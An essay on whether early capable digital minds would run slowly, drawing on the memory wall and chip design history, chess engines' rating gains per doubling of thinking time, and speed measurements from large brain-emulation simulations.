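A processor can do arithmetic only on data that has reached it. In 1995 William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for the problem of programs spending their time waiting for data. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats their reasoning with an example. A processor keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store next to its arithmetic units, and fetches everything else from main memory. If it finds 80 per cent of what it needs in the cache, one item in five has to come from main memory. If each of those fetches takes longer than five ticks of the processor's clock, memory limits the program's speed, however fast the arithmetic is.

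Gholami and colleagues also measured how quickly the problem has grown. Every two years over a 20-year period, the peak arithmetic speed of server chips grew 3-fold, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. In total, arithmetic speed rose about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth about 100-fold and link bandwidth about 30-fold.

Other measurements also show arithmetic speed growing faster than memory bandwidth, though by different margins. *Memory Bandwidth and System Balance in HPC Systems* (McCalpin, 2021) put growth for server processors at 50 to 60 per cent a year for arithmetic and about 23 per cent for bandwidth. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) found that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, and their bandwidth 17-fold. That is about 55 and 33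 per cent a year, so the gap widened more slowly for GPUs than for server processors.

Supercomputers now move far less data per operation than they once did. Jack Dongarra, an authority on measuring their speed, recalled that the old Cray-1 could move three numbers while doing two operations, in remarks reproduced in *Memory Bandwidth is the real future challenge*. Based on figures from Khan and colleagues, a leading machine of 2009 could move one number for about every seven operations, and Summit, ten years later, one for about every 60. The standard speed ranking doesn't reflect this decline because its test reuses data heavily. On a second test, which depends much more on memory, El Capitan reaches less than one per cent of its ranked speed, according to TOP500.

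Memory access also limits how fast language models write. Gholami and colleagues timed two models of nearly the same design on an Intel processor. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 produces one token at a time and has to read its parameters again for each. The two do about the same amount of arithmetic, but GPT-2 took much longer. It was even slower than BERT-Large, a bigger version that does more arithmetic.

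### Bigger minds, the same speed, more copies

AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked beside the processor. Ma and Patterson list the largest stack capacity and highest bandwidth for each generation. Dividing capacity by bandwidth gives the time needed to read a full stack once, which is also the shortest time in which a mind that fills the stack could complete one pass.

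| Year | Nvidia chip that uses this generation | Largest stack (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Time to read it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | V100 | 8 | 307 | 26 milliseconds |
| 2019 | A100 | 24 | 461 | 52 milliseconds |
| 2022 | H100 | 24 | 819 | 29 milliseconds |
| 2023 | B100 | 48 | 1,254 | 38 milliseconds |
| 2026 | Rubin R100 | 64 | 2,048 | 31 milliseconds |

These are the limits of each generation, and actual chips often have smaller stacks. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read all its memory, and Nesov's figure for Rubin is 13 milliseconds. Even so, the read time is roughly constant at about a thirtieth of a second, instead of Moravec's one second. Between 2016 and 2026, the largest mind that fits in a stack grew eightfold, while its serial speed hardly changed. A mind that stayed the same size could run nearly seven times faster.

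Arithmetic grew faster than memory or bandwidth, as Google's AI chips, called TPUs, show. The 2017 model had 16 gigabytes of memory, read it in 27 milliseconds and did 46 trillion operations a second on two-byte numbers. The 2025 model has 192 gigabytes, reads it in 26 milliseconds and does 2,300 trillion. Memory and bandwidth both grew about twelvefold, while arithmetic grew fiftyfold. A mind that fills the newer chip is therefore twelve times larger than one that fills the older chip, and runs at about the same serial speed. The newer chip also has enough arithmetic to run four times as many copies of its mind as the older chip could of its own.

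The memory wall mainly favours running many copies of a mind, until their working data fills the available memory. A small mind's speed can rise only as quickly as bandwidth grows, and a large mind gains no extra serial speed.

### Speed demons and brainiacs

Processor designers faced a related choice in the 1990s, between chips with fast clocks, which the trade press called "speed demons", and chips that did more in each tick, called "brainiacs". Digital Equipment's Alpha was the best-known speed demon. In the early 1990s it ran at up to 200 million ticks a second and started at most two instructions in each. IBM's POWER2, a brainiac, ran at about a third of that rate but could start up to six instructions per tick, provided that none depended on another's result. The two chips were broadly competitive, and neither approach won outright.

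Intel later took the fast-clock approach with its Pentium 4, which split each instruction into many short steps so that the clock could run faster. By late 2004 the chip had reached 3.8 billion ticks a second, but that autumn Intel cancelled a planned version that would have run at 4 billion. The designs that replaced it had slower clocks and did more work per tick.

Clock rates stopped rising mainly because of heat. A chip's power use rises in proportion to its clock rate and to the square of its voltage. For decades, each new generation of smaller transistors could work at a lower voltage, so designers could raise the clock rate without overheating the chip. In the mid-2000s, voltages stopped falling because such small transistors leak too much current at lower voltages. Kogge and Dally note that clock rates have been essentially flat since 2008.

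A faster clock also needs a higher voltage, so power rises roughly with the cube of the clock rate. McCalpin used this rule in an earlier version of his talk, from 2016. Halving the clock rate cuts power to about an eighth, so eight processor cores (units that each run their own stream of instructions) at half speed use about as much power as one at full speed. Together they do four times as much work, but any one line of thought takes twice as long.

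McCalpin's figures for typical Intel server chips show that designers accepted a slower clock in exchange for more arithmetic per second. In 2003 such a chip ran at 2.8 billion ticks a second, with one core that did two operations per tick. The chip on sale in early 2017 ran at 2.1 billion ticks a second when doing heavy arithmetic, with 14 cores that each did 16 operations per tick. Its clock was a quarter slower, but its peak arithmetic speed was about 84 times higher.

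#### Pollack's rule

The other way to speed up a single task was to make each core more complex, but this added little speed for the extra hardware. Fred Pollack, an Intel engineer, observed in 1999 that a core's performance grows roughly with the square root of its complexity, measured in transistors or chip area. Doubling a core's size makes it about 1.4 times as fast. If a chip has room for 16 small cores or one core 16 times as large, the large core finishes a single task in a quarter of the time a small one would take, but the 16 small cores together do four times as much work.

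Computing history is a good guide to what faster digital minds would require. As with conventional computers, making one line of thought faster would take more and more power and silicon, while adding throughput would take much less of both if the work can be split into parallel parts. This is one reason to expect hardware that runs many copies of a digital mind at moderate speed.

Pollack's rule is a poor guide to the quality of minds, even though large, complex cores were called "brainiacs". Any core can run any program that fits in memory, so a small core eventually solves every problem that a large one does, and the two differ in speed. But a small mind may never find a proof that a large mind finds, no matter how many copies of it work on the problem. If so, the case for one large mind is much stronger than the case for one large core was, and the chip industry's preference for many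 small cores is weak evidence about which minds people will build.

### The hardware lottery

The strongest historical support for the argument comes from how existing chips have shaped AI research. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) describes cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is not the best idea. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had invented most of the necessary methods by the late 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the arithmetic badly because data had to travel between processor and memory through a single narrow channel. The field's favourite programming languages also suited systems built from hand-written rules.

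GPUs, the hardware that made neural networks practical, were designed for video games. They perform many simple operations at once, and in the 2000s researchers began using them to train networks. Hooker reports that in 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and that a year later another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

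If the hardware lottery applies to size as well as method, people will build minds that fit the chips they already have. Gholami and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They plotted the memory needed to train well-known networks against the GPU memory available at the time, which showed that researchers designed new models each time GPU memory grew. Researchers preferred models that fit on one chip because splitting a model across several is difficult. People often work hard to compress even recent large language models to fit on one system.

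The same researchers point out an important exception to this evidence. The largest technology companies have teams who specialise in running models across many chips, and those companies are the most likely to build the first highly capable mind. The lottery describes a university group with one GPU much better than a company with a hundred thousand GPUs. Hooker also admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on other hardware.

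Her 2019 case is capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with objects seen from different angles. They ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about language models, warning that chips tuned for the transformer, today's dominant design, could hold back text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage at once and then refines it. Ma and Patterson give a reason to doubt this case, which is that diffusion mainly needs more arithmetic, and they consider that relatively easy to supply. If text diffusion works well, it would be one way to use the surplus arithmetic on today's chips to get faster answers from a single copy.

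### When hardware follows software

Hardware also changes to suit software. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues, in reply to Hooker, that researchers should design methods for chips that do not exist yet and so create a market for them. But Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it pays off only if people will use it for more than three years. Chip makers therefore design for models that have already proved their commercial value. A chip for very large, slow minds would probably come some years after someone had shown that such a mind was worth having. That delay supports the predicted order, but only until the chip arrives.

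Cerebras and Groq gave up memory capacity for speed by leaving out the usual external memory and filling their chips with SRAM, the very fast memory normally used for caches. Language models soon outgrew the SRAM, and extreme speed was not enough to sell chips that could hold only small models. Ma and Patterson report that both companies later had to add external memory.

Other designs have more memory for their speed. Ma and Patterson favour high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory chips used in solid-state drives. A stack would hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as the 48-gigabyte stack of high-bandwidth memory they compare it with, and would read at the same rate. Reading all of it would take about a third of a second. Flash wears out with repeated writing and is slow to begin each read, so it would hold a model's parameters while faster memory held the working data.

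Chip makers are already starting to sell different balances of arithmetic and memory for different stages of the same job. In October 2025 Qualcomm announced the AI200, a card with 768 gigabytes of LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones. By Ma and Patterson's figures, this type of memory takes about a third of a second to read in full. A month earlier Nvidia had announced the Rubin CPX for the stage when a model processes a long question. It can do a lot of arithmetic but has only 128 gigabytes of cheaper memory.

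Chips with a lot of memory don't necessarily make minds slow. Nesov estimates that a model uses only about an eighth of its parameters for each token. If so, a chip that needs a third of a second to read its whole memory could finish a pass in about 40 milliseconds, so it could hold a very large mind and still run it faster than a person talks.

### What buyers chose

This history shows what people bought, which often did not suit their programs. Khan and colleagues observe that supercomputing centres find it easier to justify spending on arithmetic speed than on anything else. Yet *Double-precision FPUs in High-Performance Computing* (2018) found that arithmetic speed limited only 6 of the 20 test programs it examined. A program typical of weather forecasting reached about 6 per cent of the machine's peak speed, and Japan's weather agency had just installed a machine with a peak of 18,000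 trillion operations a second. If buyers favour arithmetic speed beyond what their programs can use, the ratio of memory to speed in their machines is not a reliable measure of what those programs needed.

By contrast, The Shape of Code's *Memory capacity growth* argues that memory did more than processor speed to expand what software could do on personal computers, because people can wait for a slow processor but a program that doesn't fit in memory won't run. Memory doubled about every 2.3 years in systems whose makers submitted results to a standard speed test. On this view, buyers accepted some waiting in order to run larger programs, which is closer to the preference a digital mind would need to choose being capable but slow.

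Ma and Patterson report that the price per gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary server memory fell to about half its 2022 price by 2025. Prices of every kind of memory surged in 2026, but Ma and Patterson expect the gap to keep widening in the long run. An ordinary 64-gigabyte server module takes about 1.25 seconds to read in full, close to Moravec's "nice human interval". A mind held in such modules would produce about one token per second if it had to read all its parameters for each one. Building such a mind has been getting cheaper relative to building a fast one.

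In his notes to the talk, published as the University of Texas at Austin's *SC16 Invited Talk* (2016), McCalpin argued that vendors will build machines with an unusual balance only if enough customers pay for them. He suggested that designing a supercomputer around a single application starts to make sense once that application uses tens of millions of dollars of computing a year. AI companies now spend far more than that, so they could order almost any balance they wanted. They have spent most of their money on chips that can read their whole memory in a few hundredths of a second. They could have had bigger, slower minds for less money, but we can't tell from their orders how well those minds would have worked.

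## Chess: machines and people given more or less time

Chess can show how much better a player performs with more time to think, because players have numerical ratings and games are timed. Researchers can give the same player more or less time and measure how the rating changes.

The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system, which predicts results using only the gap between two players' ratings. According to The Independent's *Games*, a player 200 points ahead should score roughly 75 per cent over a long series of games, with a draw counting as half a win. The usual formula gives 64 per cent for a gap of 100 points and 91 per cent for 400. Garry Kasparov, the world champion from 1985 to 2000, had a rating of a little over 2800 in the late 1990s.

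A traditional chess program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each reply to that. It scores the final positions with a formula that counts the pieces and weighs features such as the safety of the king, then picks the move that leads to the best score if both sides play well. The program searches one ply (one move by one player) deep, then two, then three, and stops when its time runs out, so more time means a deeper search.

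A typical position has about 35 legal moves. A program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds one good reply to it, but searching one ply deeper still took programs of the early 1980s about 5.5 times as much work. Doubling the time therefore added less than half a ply to the search depth.

### What a doubling of time is worth

Ken Thompson pioneered the standard experiment with Belle, then the world computer chess champion. He had copies of Belle play one another, with one copy searching a ply deeper than the other. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results of Thompson's experiments and those that followed.

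| Program | Year | Average gain in Elo points | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 246 per ply | 20 |
| Belle | 1983 | 217 per ply | 20 |
| TechMate | 1988 | 156 per doubling of time | 32 or more |
| Hitech | 1990 | 195 per ply | 16 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 232 per ply | 16 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | 109 per doubling of speed | 50 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 228 per ply | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 200 per ply | 80 |

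The gains per ply and per doubling roughly agree. If each extra ply takes 5.5 times as much work, it requires about two and a half doublings, so Belle's 246 points per ply come to about 100 per doubling. Most of the experiments showed little sign of the gain shrinking as the search got deeper, which surprised researchers.

Heinz argued that none of these matches was long enough to show whether the gain from an extra ply shrinks as depth increases. By his formula for the margin of error, a deeper copy that scores 75 per cent over 20 games could have a true winning rate anywhere from 56 to 94 per cent, a lead of about 40 to 480 rating points. He said a match needed at least 1,000 games. He then ran seven matches of between 1,050 and 3,000 games with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. The gain shrank with depth, with 95 per cent statistical confidence. As depth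 increased, the deeper copy won less often and drew more often, while its share of losses stayed about the same. In an enlarged version of the experiment, with 24,000 games, an extra ply added 169 points at a depth of 6 plies and 84 points at 12.

Programs gain much more from extra time when they start with very little. Houdini 3, a leading program of 2013, gained about 300 points when its allowance rose from 2,000 positions per move to 4,000, but only 79 when it rose from about 2 million to 4 million. More recent programs gain less still from each doubling, and their gains also tend to shrink as thinking time grows. *Time odds matches* gives results for two of them over four successive doublings, from one second to sixteen. Komodo Dragon 2.5 gained 55, 47, 44 and 34 points. Stockfish 14 gained 37, 35, 15 and 27, and this unevenness shows how much noise remains even after thousands of games.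 All these figures come from programs playing copies of themselves, and the gains against other opponents could be different.

A mind that runs a thousand times slower gets about ten fewer doublings of thinking time in the same period. If each doubling adds 100 points, the gap is about 1,000 points, which separates a good club player from a world champion. If each adds 30 points, the gap is about 300 points, which separates an ordinary grandmaster from a world champion.

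How quickly the gain from deeper search shrinks also depends on how much the program knows about chess. Guid and Bratko had three programs analyse more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games, and found that the rate varied with the position and with the quality of the scoring formula. Lotech, a version of Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed, gained more from each ply than Hitech did. That would fit the idea that search makes up for missing knowledge, but the matches were only 16 games long.

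### Deep Blue and the PCs of 1997

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ under standard tournament time limits, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), an online study of how chess programs perform on older computers, describes Deep Blue as a supercomputer with 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built for chess. It could examine about 200 million positions a second. Six games are too few to prove that it was the stronger player, but it was clearly close to Kasparov's level.

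A good home computer of the time had a single 300-megahertz processor. In the discussion under his post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil put the best programs on such machines at 2400 to 2500, about 350 to 450 points below Kasparov. From the figures above, one can roughly estimate how much longer these programs would have needed to match him.

| Gain per doubling | Extra time needed | Time per move, if Kasparov takes three minutes |
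|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 11 to 23 times | About 35 to 70 minutes |
| 70 points | 32 to 86 times | About 1.5 to 4 hours |
| 50 points | 128 to 512 times | About 6 to 26 hours |

In 1997 a PC could probably have played at Kasparov's strength if given between half an hour and a day for each move. Cheap hardware could therefore run a slow but capable player years before it could run an equally strong fast one. The time estimate extrapolates from self-play, though, and IBM chose to spend its money on hardware that could play at match speed.

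AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives 2006 as the year programs on ordinary computers overtook the best human players. That year Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list, which rates programs on standard hardware at tournament time limits. The highest human rating was Kasparov's 2851. The list relies on games between programs, so its ratings may not be exactly comparable to human ones, but the date is supported by a match in late 2006 in which Deep Fritz, running on a PC, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. The programming blog Coding Horror's *Chess* suggests that Deep Fritz was better than Deep Blue at filtering out weak moves.

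It therefore took nine years for ordinary computers to become both stronger and faster than the best person. At first they were only slightly faster. Rybka's 51-point lead is worth about half to one doubling of thinking time, so it could have matched Kasparov with roughly 50 to 70 per cent of his time. The lead then grew quickly. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, the 2016 program Stockfish 8 was rated about 3400 on a 2019 desktop computer, and could match Kasparov with about 1/1,500 of the computation. That would cut three minutes per move to about an eighth of a second.

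The same study found that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 PC, three years before Deep Blue's victory. This is probably an overstatement, because the test used a gigabyte of memory, which almost no PC had then, though the study estimates that less memory would have moved the date by less than a year. If this is right, the hardware of the mid-1990s was already good enough for a fast, capable player, and PCs were slow because their programs were inefficient. Vinge expected the hardware to be more than ready by the time the software for a human-level mind arrived. But in chess, people had a usable, inefficient method decades before an efficient one, and the inefficient method made a slow, capable machine possible.

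Better software can still substitute for faster hardware. VandeVondele (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240906-1453*, announced that Stockfish 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14, released three years earlier, at roughly the same quality. The benefit is larger when time is short. In the ratings published by Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained 395 points at short time limits and 225 at very long ones between version 11 in 2020 and version 18 in 2026.

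### Is every capable machine a fast one?

Deep Blue and the PCs of 1997 became the main example in an argument between Erdil and Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Erdil had argued in a post that a GPU's clock speed is a poor measure of how fast an AI thinks. One commenter replied that the useful measure is how fast an AI solves problems and that, as far as the commenter knew, every AI able to do a task at all had done it far faster than people. Computers were much faster than people at arithmetic when they could do nothing else, and they now write text much faster too. Gwern thought counterexamples would be interesting but could not think of a machine that was better than people at something and also slower.

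Erdil gave the example of the chess programs of 1997, which could play like the best people only if they had orders of magnitude more time. He also thought that the first commenter's claim was true by definition, because people don't say that an AI can do a task until it beats the best humans. When Go programs played like good amateurs, nobody said that AI had mastered Go, although people could have said that it played brilliantly but very slowly.

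Gwern disagreed, arguing that people used to improve more than programs when both had a long time to think, because people examined a few promising moves deeply while programs searched a rapidly growing number of bad ones. A 1997 PC might have only 16 megabytes of memory, so extra time might stop helping once the memory was full. And if a machine can have unlimited time, computers became superhuman at chess as soon as someone wrote down a search procedure, which makes the achievement trivial.

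As another commenter pointed out, Erdil and Gwern were making different comparisons. Erdil gave the machine a day and the person three minutes, while Gwern gave both a day. Erdil's comparison is the right one for deciding whether a mind is slow but capable, because a slow mind needs more time for the same work. Gwern's comparison shows why such a mind may not be worth much. In correspondence chess, the slow PC would have faced people who could also take days over each move, and the people would probably have won.

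The triviality objection is harder to answer for a program that would need longer than the age of the universe, but correspondence chess players accept waits of half an hour to a day per move.

Erdil suggested there was some truth in a weaker claim, that machines pass quickly from being much slower than people to being much faster because the extra time they need falls steeply. In chess, the PCs went in nine years from needing at least ten times as long as Kasparov to needing less time than he did. Thirteen years after that, they needed about a thousandth of his time. Another commenter added that hardware improved so much for decades that machines now do quickly any task they could do slowly 20 years ago. The speed of today's machines is therefore little evidence of how fast the first capable ones were.

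Machines' speed advantage over people also varies greatly between tasks. One commenter in the thread estimated that computers multiply large whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than people, while a language model writing 50 tokens a second is only about 20 times faster than a quick typist.

### What people lose when they play fast

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied human players in three sets of blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game, less than 5 per cent of the normal time. In one of the sets, blitz results accounted for 81 per cent of the variation in players' ratings (a correlation of 0.9). Burns concluded that most of the difference between players comes from fast processes, such as recognising familiar patterns, though search also matters.

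This result shows that players who are good at slow chess are usually good at blitz, but they could still play blitz much worse than slow chess. The correlation would be the same if everyone played 300 points worse in blitz.

The psychologists Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) measured the loss more directly. They compared fast games between leading grandmasters at an annual event in Monaco, played at less than 30 seconds per move, with slow games between the same players, at about three minutes per move. A move counted as a blunder if a chess program rated it at least one and a half pawns worse than the program's own choice. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in slow games and 6.85 in fast ones, which Chabris and Hearst considered a substantial loss of quality.

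In *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, Gobet drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. The players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 per cent more blunders, which is a small increase if looking ahead is the main source of skill. He also criticised blunders as a measure, because top players lose more games through a build-up of small errors and a few players may have made most of the blunders. Without knowing how often weaker players blunder, nobody can convert the increase into Elo points.

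The number of blunders found also depends on the program used to check the games. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, rechecked the Monaco fast games with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves. They agreed that less time means worse play, but did not recheck the slow games. In the 2002–2007 tournaments, the rate in fast games had fallen to 5.84. They suggested that players had adapted after the World Chess Federation shortened its time limits in 2000, although the players also had higher ratings by then.

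Kasparov played exhibition matches against four to eight strong opponents at once, often a national team, while each opponent had only one game to think about. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reported that he performed only slightly below his normal level. Gobet later added four more matches and found a median performance of 2682 Elo, with the middle half of the results spread over about 200 points. Kasparov's usual rating was about 100 to 120 points higher than that median. Whether this difference is slight is debatable, since a drop of 100 points would have taken him from first in the world to about tenth.

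Assuming that playing several opponents at once cut Kasparov's time per move to between a quarter and an eighth, he lost roughly 35 to 60 rating points for each halving. Programs of the period lost about 100 points per halving when playing against themselves. On these figures, extra time should have helped machines more than people, the opposite of Gwern's claim. But matches between people and machines fit Gwern's account better. In 1994 a PC program called Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in London, three years before any machine beat him in a slow match. Two rapid games are weak evidence, but the self-play figure is also uncertain. Self-play may exaggerate how much programs gain against people, a problem Heinz noted was unresolved.

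### What a fixed search rule leaves out

A chess program can use any amount of extra time to find better moves because its rule always determines what to examine next, and the laws of chess define exactly which moves are possible and who has won. Someone trying to cure a disease or prove a theorem usually has neither. As Gwern noted in the thread, Edgar Allan Poe argued in the nineteenth century that a machine could not play chess even in principle. Until someone worked out how to search the game, unlimited time would not have helped a machine.

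People don't have such a rule either. Gobet describes a finding by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who asked players of different strengths to think aloud about a position. The world champion Max Euwe understood it better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as long. Gobet's explanation is that computers can make up for missing knowledge with an enormous search, while people examine too few positions to do so. Nobody would expect more time to bring the amateur up to Euwe's level. Language models can also spend more computation on a problem, and how much they gain depends on whether they behave more like the amateur or like the chess program.

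The shrinking gains from extra time may also be specific to chess. Perfect play exists, and two players who rarely make mistakes will mostly draw, however much longer one of them thinks. Scientific research has no such limit, so extra time could stay useful for longer, though it could stop being useful sooner if the thinker runs out of ideas to test.

Chess is also an unusual test of the argument about memory and speed, because a chess program needs very little memory for the amount of computation it does. If a 1997 PC with 16 megabytes of memory did 300 million operations a second and needed between 11 and 512 times as long as Kasparov, it would have done about 200 to 10,000 operations per byte for each second of his thinking. Moravec's estimate for the brain was one operation per byte per second. Memory puts almost no limit on how slowly a machine can run such a program, so a slow, capable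 chess player fitted easily on an ordinary PC, although a mind that needed a hundred terabytes for its knowledge would not fit on one.

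## Simulated brains and their speed

A chess program plays better the longer it searches, so its owner can trade speed for strength. A brain emulation allows less choice because it has to include every part of the original brain that matters to behaviour. This fixes its size, so a project without enough hardware can save money only by running the emulation slowly. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap for the field, counted an emulation as successful if it behaves like the original, "possibly with a speed difference". Slow but capable minds are more likely to come first through brain emulation than through any other route.

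### What a simulation stores and computes

Neurons signal to one another by sending spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, through connections called synapses. A simulation stores a few numbers for each neuron, such as its voltage, and a few for each synapse, such as its strength and the neuron it leads to. It advances in steps, usually of 0.1 or 1 millisecond of simulated time. In each step it calculates every neuron's new voltage, finds which neurons fire, and delivers their spikes. Thousands of processors can share the work within a step, but the steps must run in order.

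The amount of arithmetic depends on how much detail each simulated neuron has. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares the options. The simplest common model, which treats a neuron like a leaky bucket that fills with input and fires when it reaches a certain level, takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Dividing a neuron into compartments, so that its branches can have different voltages, adds more arithmetic for each compartment.

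Nobody yet knows how much of this detail an emulation needs. Synapses outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one, so they take up most of the memory whichever neuron model a project chooses. The amount of arithmetic needed relative to that memory ranges from little for simple neurons to a great deal for very detailed ones.

### The largest runs so far

Researchers can already simulate networks with as many neurons as a human brain. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai did so with simple neurons on a cluster of GPUs, as described in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024). *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used twice as many synapses on LineShine, a new Chinese supercomputer. The Japanese research institute RIKEN had earlier simulated 45 billion neurons and 35 trillion synapses on its Fugaku supercomputer.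 Fugaku also ran the most detailed of the large simulations, a model of the mouse cortex described in the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025).

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Time for one simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized, Fudan | 86 billion, simple | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 seconds |
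| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | 9 million, detailed | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 32 seconds |
| Human-sized, LineShine | 86 billion, simple | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | Measured in operations per second instead |

The Fudan run is the best test of the claim that a mind that fits in memory runs at human speed. Memory determined how many neurons each GPU could hold, so the cluster was about as small as it could be, yet the simulation ran around a hundred times slower than human speed. According to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), an earlier paper from the same project, each GPU had 16 gigabytes of memory and could read it at a terabyte a second. A GPU could therefore read all its memory in 16 milliseconds, but even in the fastest run a simulation step took 65 milliseconds.

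Part of the delay came from delivering spikes. One simulated second took 65 seconds when neurons fired about 7 times a second, 79 at a rate of 15, and 119 at a rate of 30. A straight line through these figures suggests that nearly 50 seconds would remain if no neuron fired at all. Lu and colleagues attributed the delay to memory access and traffic between GPUs. Some parts of the brain have far more connections than others, so some GPUs had much more to send. Placing the neurons more carefully cut the heaviest traffic by up to half.

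The mouse simulation was slow for a different reason. It divided each neuron into hundreds of compartments. Feng and colleagues report that Fugaku did about 7,300 trillion operations a second during the run, which comes to roughly 26 billion operations per neuron for each simulated second. That is about a million times as many as the simplest model needs. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, who helped lead the project, told GeekWire that simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

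Arkhipov also thought that Fugaku could hold a model of a whole macaque brain, which has six billion neurons, more than 600 times as many as the mouse model. If the computation grows in proportion to the number of neurons, the simulation would run about 20,000 times slower than real time and need nearly six hours for one second of brain activity. With neurons this detailed, computers have enough memory for a large brain long before they are fast enough to run it in real time, as Bostrom predicted in 1998.

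The LineShine run shows how far extra hardware can make up the difference. The full network needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. On four times as many nodes it ran about 3.8 times as fast, so in this range speed rose almost in proportion to the number of nodes. For a network half the size, the last doubling of nodes made it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the processors had begun to wait for one another's messages. The full run used only about one per cent of the nodes' peak arithmetic speed.

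### Brain-sized networks without a brain's abilities

These networks are as large as a brain, but none of them could hold a conversation or look for food. The LineShine program assigned connections at random, following statistics from brain scans, and the connections never changed. It can therefore save memory by recreating a synapse from a formula each time a spike uses it, instead of storing it. In a test on a small part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22 per cent. The method works only because the synapses hold nothing learned, so an emulation of a particular person would have to store them all.

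Lu and colleagues went a little further by giving their model a task. They built it from brain scans of one of the researchers and adjusted it until its simulated scan signals resembled the real ones. That researcher then rated 30 pictures for pleasantness while in a scanner, and the model's predicted ratings had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real ones. The team worked out what input would reproduce the scan signals from the researcher's visual cortex and fed that to the model, so the model never processed the pictures itself. A separate statistical formula then turned the model's activity into ratings. The result shows that signals spread through the network somewhat realistically, but it is little evidence that the model can judge pictures.

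The models also leave out much of what lets a brain adapt. Arkhipov said the mouse model lacks the brain's ability to rewire itself, the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond, and detailed sensory input. He stressed that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate.

The models closest to a real animal are much smaller. Researchers have a full wiring diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that models built from this diagram correctly predicted how neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming. A single GPU can simulate a nervous system of this size. Even at the 30 kilobytes per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues allow for a mouse, the fly's brain would fill about a twentieth of an H100's memory, and the neurons' arithmetic would use less than a hundredth of the chip's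 computing speed. So far, researchers can model only small brains with any accuracy, and those models could run fast, which fits the argument's prediction. However, even the fly models reproduce only some of what a fly does.

### What a working emulation would need

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that the main hardware limits on simulating mammal brains are now memory capacity and the links between chips, not raw processing. To see why, suppose a human brain simulated on H100s has 100 trillion synapses, each synapse needs 16 bytes of memory and eight operations per update, and the program takes 10,000 steps per simulated second.

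The most straightforward program updates every synapse at every step. To run in real time, it needs:

- **Arithmetic:** 8 million trillion operations a second. The H100's advertised rates come from units that multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, which are little use for such scattered work. Its general-purpose units do about 67 trillion operations a second on four-byte numbers, so the job takes about 120,000 chips.
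- **Memory capacity:** 1,600 terabytes, which takes 20,000 chips.
- **Memory bandwidth:** 16 million terabytes a second just to read the synapses, which takes 4.8 million chips.

Bandwidth is by far the tightest limit. The 20,000 chips needed to hold the full brain could run it at only about 1/240 of real-time speed.

Nearly all of this work is unnecessary, though. If a typical neuron fires between one and five times a second, then in more than 99.9 per cent of the steps a given synapse receives no spike. A synapse's state fades predictably between spikes, so the program can skip the synapse until a spike arrives, then calculate its current state in a single update of about 100 operations.

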